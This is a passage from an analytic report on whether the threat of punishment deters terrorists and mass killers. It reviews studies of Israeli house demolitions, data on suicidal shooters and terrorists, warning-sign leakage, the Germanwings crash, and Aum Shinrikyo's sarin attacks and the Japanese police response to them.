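Punishing terrorists can also provoke more terrorism by angering people who then join or help them, an effect researchers call backlash. In a 2009 study of Northern Ireland, Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte tested whether backlash or deterrence better fit the data from 1969 to 1992. They estimated how the risk of new attacks changed after each of six prominent British measures. The results generally favoured backlash. The risk fell significantly only after Operation Motorman, a surge of troops in 1972. The troops took back neighbourhoods that paramilitaries had controlled, so the risk may have fallen more because of denial than because of fear of punishment.

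A more recent study seemed to extend Nagin's conclusion to terrorism. In *Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism*, Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues used data on 28 European Union countries from 2006 to 2021 and reported less terrorism after more arrests and convictions, but not after longer sentences.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values*, could not reproduce these results. The variable meant to measure terrorist attacks had 292 different values where the attack rate was zero, and it tended to be lower where the true attack rate was higher. The study reported 420 observations, but Fitzgerald estimates that the real data could support at most 180 and that undisclosed filled-in values made up the rest. When he left the missing data as missing, he found no statistically significant effect of arrests, charges, convictions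 or sentence length. The study is therefore poor evidence that certainty of punishment deters terrorists, but the failed replication isn't evidence against deterrence.

*Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?* (2025) compares the effect of arrests across settings and cautions that results from one place may not hold elsewhere. That seems right, since an arrest that ends a plot in one country may start a riot in another.

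### The demolition of suicide bombers' homes

The Israeli army reasoned that a suicide bomber might still care what happened to his relatives. It had demolished the homes of suspected attackers from 1967 until 1998, under a regulation left over from British rule. It resumed in October 2001 with the home of a man who had killed 21 people in Tel Aviv.

*Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) tested whether the Israeli army's house demolitions deterred suicide attacks, and separated punitive demolitions from precautionary ones. In a punitive demolition, the army destroyed or sealed the home of a suicide bomber or of someone it suspected of involvement in an attack. In a precautionary demolition, it destroyed a house because of its location, for example near the Egyptian border or beside a road that Israeli settlers used, and did not claim that the residents had done anything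 wrong.

Benmelech and colleagues had data on the home towns of all 150 Palestinian suicide attackers between September 2000 and December 2005, and on the date and place of every punitive demolition. They examined whether demolitions in a district were followed by fewer attackers from that district the next month. Violent districts have more attackers and more demolitions, so the researchers compared each district mainly with itself at other times. They also controlled for year-to-year changes that affected all districts.

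| | Punitive demolitions | Precautionary demolitions |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the demolition | What a resident had done, or what the army suspected | Where the house stood |
| Houses in the data | 628 | 1,172, in 2004 and 2005 only |
| Typical increase considered (one standard deviation) | About 2 houses a month in a district | About 8 houses a month in a district |
| Change in suicide attackers the next month | 11.7% fewer | 48.7% more |

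The two percentages differ so much mainly because the typical increase in demolitions is different for each type. Each punitive demolition is followed by an estimated 6 percent or so fewer attackers, and each precautionary one by about 5 percent more. Benmelech and colleagues conclude that violence deters when it targets selected people and backfires when it is indiscriminate.

The average district produced about one suicide attacker every seven months. The estimate implies that the army had to demolish about 115 homes to prevent one attack in such a district, and about 25 in Nablus, which produced the most attackers. Six or seven people lived in a typical demolished house, so even the lower figure means that roughly 160 people lost their homes for each attacker deterred.

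The result for precautionary demolitions is fragile. It comes from less than two years of data, with fewer than 30 suicide attackers. It is statistically significant only when the analysis uses whole districts and leaves out Rafah, where more than half of these demolitions took place. Benmelech and colleagues left Rafah out because it was so unlike everywhere else, but a finding that depends on this choice deserves caution.

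*When Deterrence Backfires* (Freedman and Klor, 2023) examines how demolitions affected Palestinians' political views. According to the Peace Science Digest's *How Indiscriminate Counterterrorism Can Backfire*, views in a district became more radical after precautionary demolitions, while punitive demolitions had no clear effect.

### Did the demolitions really deter anyone?

The effect of punitive demolitions faded after about a month, and demolitions in one district had no significant effect on neighbouring ones. Deterrence explains neither finding well, because the policy applied everywhere and continued for years, so a would-be bomber had as much to fear for his family three months after a demolition as one month after it. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that potential attackers are short-sighted. They also mention a theory that regularly walking past a demolished house humiliates people,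 which makes them passive.

Fallah (2023), in *No, Punitive House Demolition Does Not Reduce Suicide Bombing*, argues that something other than punitive demolitions reduced the attacks. In the spring of 2002 the Israeli army launched a huge operation in West Bank cities. It arrested militants, destroyed bomb workshops and imposed curfews, and punitive demolitions increased soon afterward. A ceasefire in the summer of 2003 also changed the level of violence within a few weeks. Controls for each year cannot remove changes that happen within a year, so Fallah controlled for each month instead. The estimated effect of punitive demolitions became smaller and was no longer statistically significant.

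Fallah's figures don't establish his conclusion that the true effect is zero. The estimate in his main results table works out to about 2 percent fewer attackers for each demolished house, although his text gives a figure closer to zero. The uncertainty around the table's estimate runs from about 9 percent fewer attackers to about 5 percent more, a range that includes both no effect and the effect that Benmelech and colleagues reported. Fallah has shown that their evidence for deterrence is weak, but the data are probably too sparse to show whether the demolitions deterred a few people.

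Fallah's results for arrests are more encouraging. From May 2002 onward, each additional arrest in a district was associated with about 2 percent fewer suicide attackers from that district the next month. Fallah found no significant effect over the uprising as a whole, perhaps because the army made far fewer arrests early on. The effect after May 2002 looks more like incapacitation and disruption than fear of punishment, and it required more than 25,000 arrests in about five years.

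Israeli officials have mostly defended house demolitions with stories about families. Some relatives of would-be bombers contacted the army to stop an attack, hoping to save their house. Udi Shani, the general who led a military committee on the policy, said in The New Republic that such experiences persuaded most of the professionals to support it. If these stories are typical, the policy may have worked by frightening parents and brothers, who expected to go on living, into helping the army disrupt plots, without changing many bombers' minds. This would not work against an attacker who lives alone and tells nobody.

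Israel suspended punitive demolitions in 2005 on the advice of Shani's committee, but accounts of the reasons conflict. The Israel Democracy Institute says the committee found that demolitions caused more hatred than deterrence and even encouraged attacks. The Jerusalem Post (2023) describes an empirical study that reached much the same conclusion. Shani, however, denied that the committee had ever made a specific analysis rejecting deterrence, and attributed its advice to a mixture of factors, including moral concerns and public relations. The committee's verdict is therefore not strong statistical evidence for or against deterrence. Israel resumed the demolitions in 2014, and by 2023, according to The Jerusalem Post, nearly the whole defence establishment believed that they worked.

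### Collective punishment

The main objection to demolishing suspects' homes is that it punishes people for what somebody else did, and even a clear deterrent effect would not answer it. According to figures Fallah cites, 47 percent of the suspects whose homes the army demolished were dead at the time of the demolition, 32 percent were in prison and 21 percent were still at large. The people who lost their homes were mostly the suspects' parents, wives and children.

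The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids collective penalties and bars an occupying power from destroying private property unless military operations make this absolutely necessary. Human Rights Watch has said that punitive demolitions may amount to a war crime. Critics also point out that Israel has not demolished the homes of Israeli civilians who committed similar attacks.

The Israeli Supreme Court has generally allowed the demolitions. Its judges reasoned that the purpose was to deter, not to punish, and that deterrence could count as a military necessity. One judge accepted that a family would lose its home and that nobody could be sure the measure worked, but thought the state had few other defences against "human bombs". When the court rejected a challenge to the policy in 2014, it relied partly on an early version of the research by Benmelech and colleagues. The legal justification therefore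 depends on a deterrent effect that later analysis has made doubtful.

### The people an average leaves out

All these studies measure changes in the total number of crimes or attacks when a policy changes. Those changes come from people at the margin, who were close enough to giving up that a little more risk deterred them.

Suppose 1,000 people would commit a certain crime next year, and nothing could deter 10 of them. A new policing strategy stops 130 of the other 990. Crime falls by 13 percent, which matches the best result in the patrol experiment. Crime would also fall by 13 percent if the strategy had stopped the same share of the most determined people as of everyone else, so researchers cannot tell from the total whether it deterred any of them. This hardly matters for burglary, because the city has 130 fewer burglaries either way, but if the crime were releasing a pandemic pathogen,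 those 10 people would pose almost all of the danger.

The same studies may also understate deterrence. Most of them compare more punishment with less, or more police with fewer, and hardly any compare punishment with none. A study of longer sentences or extra patrols would not detect people whom the ordinary threat of prison already stops, and there could be many such people among those who have imagined a mass killing.

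Suicide bombers resemble the attackers of most concern more than burglars do, but only to a limited extent. The bombers in the Israeli data mostly belonged to organisations with political aims. Benmelech and colleagues could locate the local commander in 114 cases, and in 103 he came from the same district as the bomber. A fall in bombings might mean that commanders or helpers were deterred while the volunteers were as willing as ever. A lone actor has no commander to deter. An omnicidal attacker wants his own relatives to die with everyone else, so a threat to their house gives him no reason to stop.

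Statistical studies also need many cases. The records of 150 suicide attackers over five years were not enough to settle whether one policy deterred them, and far fewer people have seriously tried to kill a large share of humanity.

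## Data on attackers who die or plan to die

Suicidal attackers are too rare for most statistical studies of punishment, but researchers can examine each case using diaries, court files, medical records and online posts. Several databases collect these details, mostly about terrorists and American mass shooters. A large share of the mass shooters in these databases meant to die, compared with a much smaller share of the terrorists.

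### Mass shooters

The Violence Project, an American research group, keeps a database of mass public shootings in the United States since 1966. It includes a shooting if the attacker killed at least four other people with firearms, mainly in a public place, and not as part of another crime such as a robbery or a domestic dispute. *Trends and Recommendations* (Peterson and Densley, 2026) counts 202 such shooters up to 2025. During the attack, 35.5 percent killed themselves and another 20 percent provoked the police into killing them. In most other kinds of homicide, the killer rarely commits suicide.

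People often quote a higher figure, that about 70 percent of mass shooters were suicidal. The Violence Project's *Mass Shooter Database* reports that 69 percent had a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. But the National Institute of Justice divides the same figure into 30 percent who were suicidal before the shooting and another 39 percent who were suicidal during it. The timing matters for deterrence because a man who attempted suicide years before his attack may hope to survive it and may fear prison as much as anyone.

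*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction for the 170 shooters in the database up to 2019. It found that 68 intended to die in the shooting, 53 had been suicidal earlier, and 47 showed no sign of either. For the share who intended to die, about 40 percent is therefore a better estimate than 70 percent. The 40 percent figure may be too low, because the researchers treated missing information as a "no".

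More shooters died than had clearly planned to. Some may have decided to die only when the police arrived, and some murderers kill themselves to avoid punishment. These murderers fear prison but can escape it by dying, which in the economic model limits how much any sentence can deter them. For someone who would rather die than spend 40 years in prison, the threat of 40 years is no worse than the threat of death.

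Other definitions give somewhat lower death rates. Adam Lankford, a criminologist at the University of Alabama, studied 185 American shooters from 1966 to 2010 who each killed or injured at least two people. According to Popular Science's *How Often Do Mass Shooters Die In Their Attacks?*, 48 percent died, 38 percent by suicide. PsyPost describes a study of mass murderers that also included killings within families, and 31 percent of the murderers in it died. Those who died killed 0.9 more people on average than those who survived.

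### Terrorists

Most American terrorists seem to want to live. McBride, Haney and colleagues (2024) examined 320 people who carried out non-Islamist terrorist attacks in the United States from 2001 to 2020. They looked for a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts, an intention to die in the attack, and death by suicide during or just after it. They found at least one of these in 62 people (19.3 percent). The National Institute of Justice's *Suicidality Among Domestic Terrorists* reports that about 10 percent intended to die and 3.4 percent died by suicide, but cautions that the sample is too small to generalize to all domestic terrorists.

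However, McBride and colleagues found that terrorists who killed four or more people were not significantly less suicidal than mass shooters, so the low average is little reassurance about the deadliest attackers.

The main worldwide source of data is the Global Terrorism Database, run by the START research consortium at the University of Maryland. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) defines a suicide attack as one where there is evidence that the attacker did not intend to escape alive. In *Suicide Bombing Terrorism*, Tin, Galehan and colleagues (2021) found that 5,416 of the 82,217 terrorist bombings between 1970 and 2019 met this definition. These were 6.6 percent of the bombings but caused 38.5 percent of the deaths. The average suicide bombing killed almost ten people, possibly including the bomber, compared with about one for other bombings.

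A bomber who doesn't need an escape route can walk into a crowd, choose when to detonate, and attack places he couldn't get out of. *A Situated Comparison of Suicide and Non-Suicide Terrorist Plots and Homicides* covers the United States from 1990 to 2014 and finds that suicide terrorists were significantly more likely to attack secure targets. Guards who can catch an attacker only on his way out offer little protection against someone who plans to die.

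| Attackers or attacks | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 202 US mass public shooters, 1966–2025 | Killed himself or provoked police to kill him | 55.5% |
| 170 US mass public shooters, 1966–2019 | Intended to die | 40% |
| 185 US mass shooters, 1966–2010, wider definition | Died in the attack | 48% |
| 320 non-Islamist US terrorists, 2001–2020 | Intended to die | About 10% |
| 82,217 terrorist bombings worldwide, 1970–2019 | Attacker did not intend to escape alive | 6.6% |

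Accepting a high risk of death is different from planning to die. According to START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020), 5,460 of the more than 20,300 people who died in terrorist attacks in 2019 were attackers. Many were killed in Afghanistan, where the Taliban often lost large numbers of fighters in its attacks. Some of these attackers presumably hoped to survive, as soldiers do.

Organisations also use suicide bombers partly for convenience. HSToday's *The Global Trajectory of Suicide Terrorism* reports that suicide bombings fell from 306 in 2018 to 55 in 2024. The Taliban's return to power in Afghanistan explains part of the fall, but many groups also turned to drones, rockets and other weapons that work from a distance. A pathogen or a cyberattack doesn't require the attacker to be present either. Attackers who use them may therefore be less likely to expect to die than those who use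 guns, and more of them would then fear prison if they thought the police could trace the attack.

Researchers disagree about whether suicide terrorists are suicidal in the ordinary sense. *A comparative analysis of suicide terrorists and rampage, workplace, and school shooters* (Lankford, 2013) found that the terrorists had many of the same troubles as the shooters, including isolation, family problems and a recent personal crisis. But McBride and colleagues cite a 2017 study of far-right and jihadist attacks in the United States in which suicide attackers were no more likely than other attackers to have attempted suicide before. Ordinary suicide prevention might reach some terrorists if Lankford is right, but it would miss many of them if the 2017 study is right.

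### Pilots and the Germanwings crash

Airline pilots pass medical checks, work beside colleagues and have careers to lose, but they also control machines that can kill hundreds of people. In *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft*, Kenedi and colleagues (2016) searched medical journals, accident records and news reports for civilian cases up to April 2015, excluding terrorism. They found 65 pilots who killed only themselves and 18 cases of murder-suicide or attempted murder-suicide, in which 732 people died. Pilots were responsible for 13 of these cases and passengers for the other five. About one in six of the suicidal pilots therefore killed other people or tried to.

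Six of the 13 were flying passenger airliners, and their crashes caused 572 of the deaths. Kenedi and colleagues class three of the six cases as only probable. But they think the overall count of pilot suicides is too low, because investigators tend to record a suicide only when the evidence is overwhelming. Such crashes are still extremely rare compared with the more than 36 million flights airlines made in 2014 alone.

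In the best-known case, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit on 24 March 2015 and flew the aircraft into the French Alps. Wikipedia's *Suicide by pilot* describes him as suicidal and gives the death toll as 150, everyone on board. He had hidden from the airline that doctors considered him unfit to work. German investigators found torn-up sick notes at his home, including one for the day of the crash.

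No court could punish the pilot after the crash, and he knew that when he locked the cockpit door. The only penalty that could affect him was the earlier and much smaller one of losing his medical certificate, and with it his career, which probably gave him a reason to hide his illness. Kenedi and colleagues warn that stigma and the fear of losing their livelihood can keep pilots from seeking treatment, and cite evidence that some suicidal pilots had concealed a psychiatric history on medical forms. In such cases, the threat of a penalty may deter pilots from seeking help without deterring the crash.

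Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after September 11, 2001, to keep hijackers out, but this time the locked door kept out the one person who might have saved the aircraft. Insiders are also common among mass shooters. Peterson and Densley report that 55 percent had a direct connection to the place they attacked, and many knew its security procedures and could get around them.

Within days of the crash, the European aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times, advice it relaxed in 2016. The rule is a form of denial, and Kenedi and colleagues found some evidence for it. In five of the six airliner cases, the pilot seems to have waited until he was alone. In the sixth, in 1982, two colleagues fought a Japanese captain for the controls as he tried to crash into Tokyo Bay. The crash killed 24 people, but 147 survived, including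 the captain. An earlier study of private and other non-airline flying found that the odds of suicide were about 35 percent lower when a second person was on board.

There are also reasons to doubt the rule. When one pilot leaves, the second person in the cockpit is usually a flight attendant, who has had less medical screening than a pilot and in some aircraft could reach an axe. One attendant might not be able to stop a determined pilot, since in the Japanese case it took two men. Six cases are too few to tell whether the rule prevents more crashes than it makes possible.

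### Whether anyone could have noticed

Many attackers disclose their intentions beforehand, which researchers call leakage. Estimates of the share who do range from about a fifth to nearly nine in ten, largely because researchers count different things. The figures below come from Peterson, Erickson and colleagues and from Lankford and colleagues.

| Attackers | What counted as leakage | Share |
|---|---|---|
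| 170 US mass public shooters | Told somebody about a planned shooting | 21% |
| The same 170 shooters | Told somebody they intended any kind of violence | 46.5% |
| Active shooters in an FBI study, 2000–2013 | Openly expressed violent thoughts or intent | 56% |
| 115 public mass shooters, 1990–2014 | Any form of leakage | 58% |
| 30 adult mass murderers | Any form of leakage | 67% |
| Attackers in 37 school shootings | At least one other person knew of the idea or plan | 81% |
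| Attackers in the 15 deadliest shootings, 1998–2018 | Expressed violent thoughts or intent | 87% |

The first two rows describe the same people. A remark such as "somebody is going to get hurt" would count only in the second row, and it is much less useful to the police. The figures also depend on which attackers are included. Teenagers often tell their classmates, and 12 of the 13 people who attacked primary or secondary schools in the data of Peterson, Erickson and colleagues had leaked something.

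Few of these disclosures went directly to anyone whose job was to respond. Of the 79 shooters who leaked, two told the police and three told a mental health professional. More often they told a partner, a colleague or a friend, who might not have taken it seriously or known whom to call.

Leakage was also less common among shooters who intended to die in the attack, the group punishment is least likely to deter. It occurred in 66 percent of cases where the shooter had been suicidal earlier (35 of 53), but in only 43 percent of cases where he intended to die (29 of 68). The researchers found no record that the other 39 shooters who intended to die had warned anyone.

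Lone terrorists seem to leak their intentions even less often. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, found that lone domestic terrorists who killed people had leaked less often than either mass shooters or terrorists who killed as part of a group. A lone actor has no accomplices to talk to, and with help from AI he may not need any. CNA also found that 61.5 percent of all the domestic terrorists in its data had been in contact with police, mental health professionals, teachers or similar people. Those contacts were chances to notice warning signs, but there may have been none at the time.

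### The people missing from the data

All these databases include only people who attacked or tried to. They therefore omit anyone who considered an attack but gave up for fear of prison, a gap that more careful research cannot fill.

Suppose a database contains 100 mass killers, of whom 60 meant to die and 40 hoped to live. Suppose also that the threat of prison affects only people who hope to live. The same 100 cases could come from either of two imaginary countries.

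| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who meant to die | 60 | 60 |
| Attackers who hoped to live | 40 | 40 |
| People who hoped to live and gave up for fear of prison | 3,960 | 10 |
| Share of those hoping to live whom prison deterred | 99% | 20% |
| Share of attackers who would be suicidal if nobody feared prison | 1.5% | 55% |

Researchers can observe only the first two rows. Deterrence prevents thousands of attacks in country A and almost none in country B, but the two databases look identical. A high share of suicidal killers could mean that prison deters nearly everyone else. It could also mean that despair leads people to kill, so that most people who consider a mass shooting are already suicidal. The American figures fit either explanation, but they do show that some people attack despite the threat of severe punishment, and that many of them expected to die.

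Selection also affects the leakage figures. If 70 of 100 people planning attacks tell somebody, and the police stop half of those 70, 65 people go on to attack, 35 of whom had told somebody. The leakage rate in a database of completed attacks would then be 54 percent instead of 70. The Global Terrorism Database has this problem because START leaves out plots in which the attackers never set off for the target.

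Some databases instead select for cases with warning signs. *Introducing Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings (SISMS)* (Schildkraut, Greene-Colozzi and Martaindale, 2026) describes a collection of 171 American mass shootings, all with confirmed warning signs. The collection is useful for studying what those signs look like, but it cannot show how often attackers give them.

Hindsight can also make warning signs look more predictive than they are. After a massacre, investigators and journalists question people who knew the killer, and remarks that had seemed trivial take on a new meaning. They rarely look into the many people who make similar remarks and never hurt anyone. Even if half of all mass shooters reveal their plans beforehand, the chance that any one person who talks about violence will commit a massacre could still be tiny.

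### Whether help could work where threats do not

An attacker's intention to die makes deterrence harder, but it may also offer a way to prevent attacks. People who want to kill themselves are often unsure about it, and the wish can pass. Kenedi and colleagues mention a flight student who set out to crash, then asked for help and landed safely. They also cite a study of US Air Force pilots who had attempted suicide, in which 79 percent were able to return to flying after treatment and a medical assessment.

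Peterson and Densley think mass public shootings often resemble suicidal crises in which the violence also turns outward. They therefore want employers, schools and police to include suicide prevention in their response to worrying behaviour, and courts to be able to remove guns temporarily from people in crisis. They prefer cooperation to arrest, partly because, they say, most potential attackers have no criminal record. But 58 percent of the shooters in their own data had had contact with the criminal justice system, which makes this reason less persuasive.

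The statistical evidence for treating leakage as a cry for help comes from Peterson, Erickson and colleagues. They found that the odds of leaking were 3.7 times as high for shooters who had previously been suicidal as for those who had shown no sign of it, after adjusting for age, location and other factors. The odds were seven times as high for shooters who had received counselling as for those who had not. The researchers worry that punishing people for leakage could make a crisis worse and teach others to keep quiet. If so, prosecution might discourage people from revealing their plans without discouraging them from attacking.

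These results are uncertain, especially for the attackers most relevant to this report. The plausible range for the figure of 3.7 runs from 1.0, which would mean no difference, to 13.6. Shooters who intended to die in the attack had only 1.5 times the odds of leaking that other shooters had, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Shooters whose crimes were driven by psychosis were less likely to leak than others.

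This evidence also doesn't show that treatment has prevented a mass killing. The Air Force pilots had tried to kill only themselves, and Kenedi and colleagues insist that suicide and murder-suicide are different problems with different risk factors. Helping suicidal people would probably prevent some attacks, though nobody knows how many, and it would be worth doing even if it prevented none.

Crisis intervention is probably most useful against attackers whose plans depend on a temporary state of mind. The Violence Project found evidence of significant planning in only 31 percent of mass shooters. Building a biological weapon would take much longer than buying a rifle, so many suicidal crises would pass before the weapon was ready. AI that shortened the work would leave less time for them to pass. An apocalyptic attacker who expects to survive may not be in a suicidal crisis. He may have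 a stable belief, friends who share it and no wish for help.

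## Aum Shinrikyo and the Japanese police

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had the kind of stable, shared apocalyptic belief that crisis intervention is least likely to affect. It was rich, it employed trained scientists, and its leaders wanted to bring on the end of the world. On 20 March 1995, two days before the police planned to raid the group, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. For most of the group's existence it faced no credible threat of punishment, so most of its history is not a fair test of whether such a threat can restrain people like its leaders.

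The most detailed account of Aum Shinrikyo's weapons is *オウム真理教* (the group's name in Japanese), a 2012 study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They interviewed former members, some on death row, and warn that the members' memories had gaps and their accounts reflected their own points of view. Much of the police side comes from Takashi Kakimi, who directed the Criminal Affairs Bureau of Japan's National Police Agency at the time and said almost nothing about the case for nearly three decades.

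### A leader who expected to survive

Shoko Asahara, a nearly blind acupuncturist, founded Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara first taught that he and his followers would avert the apocalypse, then that it was inevitable and only members would survive, and finally that the group should hasten it.

Failure seems to have pushed Asahara toward mass violence. He had said that preventing Armageddon would take 30,000 renunciants, meaning followers who gave up their families and possessions, but at the end of 1989 he had 390. He and 24 other members then ran for parliament. According to Danzig and colleagues, who draw on the religion scholar Ian Reader for much of this history, he had already decided to hasten Armageddon but thought that an election might give him control of Japan without violence. He would take a loss as a divine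 sign to go ahead with destruction. In February 1990 he won 1,783 votes out of about 500,000. Two months later, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, he declared that salvation was only for some and that mass destruction would purify the world.

Kallenborn and Ackerman write that Asahara expected to emerge from the apocalypse as a new Christ. His plans included underwater cities for use after a third world war, an idea he took from a television cartoon. Prison or execution could therefore deprive him of the future he wanted.

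Asahara also gave his followers a religious excuse for murder. In a sermon in April 1989, he taught that an enlightened person may kill somebody who is heading for hell, because the victim will then have a better rebirth. This teaching might ease a killer's guilt, but he would still risk prison.

### The Sakamoto murders

Aum Shinrikyo's crimes began slightly before it gained legal recognition. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff study by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, traces them back almost to the date of recognition. In September 1988 a member accidentally drowned during religious training, and the leaders secretly burned his body because they wanted recognition and feared bad publicity. A few months later his friend decided to leave the group. Asahara was afraid the friend would go to the police and had him strangled.

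The Tokyo government at first refused to recognise Aum as a religious corporation because parents had complained about the group taking in their children. Members sent letters, demonstrated and threatened to sue the governor, and in August 1989 the city gave in. Recognition brought tax advantages and some legal protection against state interference. Police could still investigate Aum for murder, but its legal status and readiness to sue gave officials reasons to be careful. Schreiber (2026), a writer who has lived in Tokyo since 1966, reports that Aum started more than 60 lawsuits in the 18 months after recognition.

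Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the families of Aum members, had found evidence of fraud and told Aum's representatives on 31 October 1989 that he would make it public. Six members planned to ambush him on his way home and make his death look natural. But they had chosen a public holiday, so he was at home with his wife and their one-year-old son. In the early hours of 4 November they broke in and killed all three, because they thought this was necessary to avoid discovery. Fear of the police did not deter them from killing Sakamoto, and it probably led them to kill his wife and son as well.

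The killers also knew that the penalty for what they had done was death. A few days later, Asahara called them together and an aide read out the criminal law, though nobody mentioned Sakamoto.

Sakamoto's relatives found his wallet untouched and an Aum badge in the apartment. The police did not go to the group until 16 days after the murders, by which time Asahara and several of his lieutenants were in Germany. The badge did not prove who had entered the apartment, and the killers had buried the bodies in separate prefectures. However, *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of Kakimi's 2025 book, notes that the police received a tip from a follower and suggests that a determined investigation might have prevented the later killings. (The review dates the disappearance to October, when Sakamoto last met the group.)

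### A biological programme that nobody noticed

After losing the election, Asahara ordered his scientists to make biological weapons. In 1990 members sprayed what they believed to be botulinum toxin around Tokyo some 20 to 40 times, and in 1993 they tried anthrax. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. The group probably never obtained a microbe suitable for a weapon.

The police knew nothing of this, but the group's fear of them still hindered its work. The group chose not to order microbes from a supplier in case somebody traced the purchase. Asahara's doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, recalled telephoning the US Centers for Disease Control and hanging up when asked who he was and why he wanted the material.

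In October 1990 the police arrested three Aum leaders on suspicion of fraud over a land purchase in the village of Namino. The police did not know that the group was preparing to make chemical weapons there. Aum's leaders assumed that a raid was coming, so they dismantled the site and removed all traces of their chemical and biological work. The three spent about 50 days in custody, and disputes with the village then took up a great deal of the leaders' time. The biological programme did not restart until 1992.

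When Aum members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in the summer of 1993, neighbours complained about the stench. Police came to investigate, and the group moved the work to Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji. Bleek reports that the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The police were responding to a complaint about a smell and had no particular reason to look for a weapon. Kakimi, who took over his bureau that September, told The Japan Times (2025) that the police did not then regard the group as dangerous.

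### From Matsumoto to the newspaper report

The chemical weapons worked better. On 27 June 1994, members released sarin from a truck in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges they expected to rule against the group in a land dispute. The judges survived, but eight other people died. Some accounts give seven deaths, presumably because one victim died much later. Estimates of the injured range from 200 to more than 600.

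Local police at first suspected a resident who had reported the gas and kept chemicals at home. But other detectives in the Nagano police, according to Schreiber, took about a month to trace purchases of sarin ingredients to one of Aum's front companies. By early August the police knew that a judge in the Aum case was among the injured, and they had found a mention of sarin in an Aum newsletter that predated the attack. In October a detective disguised as a hiker picking wild vegetables collected soil near the group's buildings in Kamikuishiki. On 16 November the national police laboratory reported that the soil contained a chemical left when sarin breaks down.

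This was strong evidence that somebody had made sarin at the site. But as Danzig and colleagues point out, Japan had no law against making poison gas, so the police could not prosecute anybody for that alone. They needed a specific murder, assault or abduction to prosecute. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) gives Kakimi's account of the plan his bureau drew up nine days after the soil result. About 600 investigators would search the group's property within two to three months over the confinement of a former nurse, and later search more widely over the confinement of an innkeeper. On 15 December the agency's heads discussed the plan for an hour and decided it was premature.

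Kakimi says the police did not have enough evidence to arrest suspects in either confinement case. The review of his book adds several practical reasons for the delay:

- Each prefecture's police could investigate only crimes connected with its own territory. The Tokyo force had the best investigators and equipment, but Aum had not yet committed a known crime there.
- Officers might die in a raid on a sarin factory, and the police would have to borrow protective clothing from the Defense Agency.
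- The police also had to consult prosecutors, and the prefectural forces shared little information with one another.

Danzig and colleagues mention the wide freedom that Japan allowed religious organisations, and the low priority it gave to terrorism.

On 1 January 1995 the Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, reported the soil result on its front page. Nakagawa had expected the news to come out eventually, but not so soon. The leaders ordered him to destroy the group's nerve agents and illegal drugs, and he did not sleep for the first three days. Destroying them and hiding the equipment took until the end of February. Members disguised the factory by covering the outside with sheeting and putting a statue of the Buddha at the entrance.

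Yet the group kept attacking people. On 4 January, three days after the story appeared, a member attacked the head of an association for Aum's victims with a nerve agent, but the target survived. At the end of the month, the group attacked a rival religious leader. Nakagawa also kept back an ingredient for making more sarin.

### The raid and the subway attack

On 24 February the Criminal Affairs Bureau decided to search in early March, now with about 3,000 investigators. Four days later, Aum members abducted Kiyoshi Kariya, who worked at a notary's office in Tokyo, and he died while they held him. This gave the Tokyo police a case of their own, and a fingerprint linked it to a member of Aum. On 17 March the two police agencies effectively chose 22 March for the raid. They met again on 19 March but could not agree on the arrangements or set a final date. Kakimi intended to settle the date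 the next day.

The leaders of Aum had already found out about the police raid, and on 18 March they planned an attack. It is unclear how they found out. A weekly magazine had just reported that the police were preparing a major raid, but said it would come after the spring elections, probably by early May. Six members of the Tokyo police were followers of Aum, so one of them may have warned the group.

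On the morning of 20 March, five members punctured bags of sarin on five trains. The trains ran on three lines that meet at Kasumigaseki, near police headquarters, and the leaders timed the attack for the arrival of the morning shift. Each man had a driver to help him escape.

Published death tolls for the Tokyo attack differ mostly by date. In October 1995, prosecutors at Asahara's trial gave figures of 11 dead and 3,796 injured. The count later rose to 13 dead and 6,252 injured, and recent Japanese accounts give 14 deaths. Schreiber's figure of just over 600 injured is much lower than these and may refer to the Matsumoto attack instead. The larger injury totals are broad, mainly because they include people who sought compensation. Danzig and colleagues think that perhaps a few hundred people suffered severe physical harm.

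The police carried out their raids on 22 March. Members made several smaller attacks that spring. On 16 May, officers found Asahara in a hidden room and arrested him. *Tokyo subway sarin attack*, an encyclopedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports more than 200 arrests and 13 death sentences. The police caught the last three fugitives in 2012, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*. Japan hanged Asahara on 6 July 2018 and had executed the other 12 by the end of that month. The government withdrew the group's religious status in October 1995, but the US State Department's *Aum Supreme Truth (Aum)* (2000) notes that an official panel decided in 1997 not to outlaw it.

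The punishment was about as certain and severe as it could be, but it came 23 years after the attack. Nothing the group had experienced before March 1995 would have led its leaders to expect it.

### Did the wish for catastrophe defeat deterrence?

On one reading, nothing could have deterred people who wanted the world to end. Danzig and colleagues found no sign that the risk of punishment weakened the group's commitment to chemical and biological weapons. The leaders carried on through years of failure and a series of accidents, including one in December 1993 that badly poisoned a member during an attempted assassination. In the economic model, people who place an enormous value on success behave this way.

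Most of Aum's known victims before the subway attack were people who had got in its way, including a member who wanted to leave, a lawyer, a suspected police informer, and the neighbours of some judges. A criminal gang might have attacked the same targets for the same reasons. Aum also had little strategy in choosing its weapons. Danzig and colleagues compare Asahara and his scientists to children in a playground who lose interest in one toy and pick up another.

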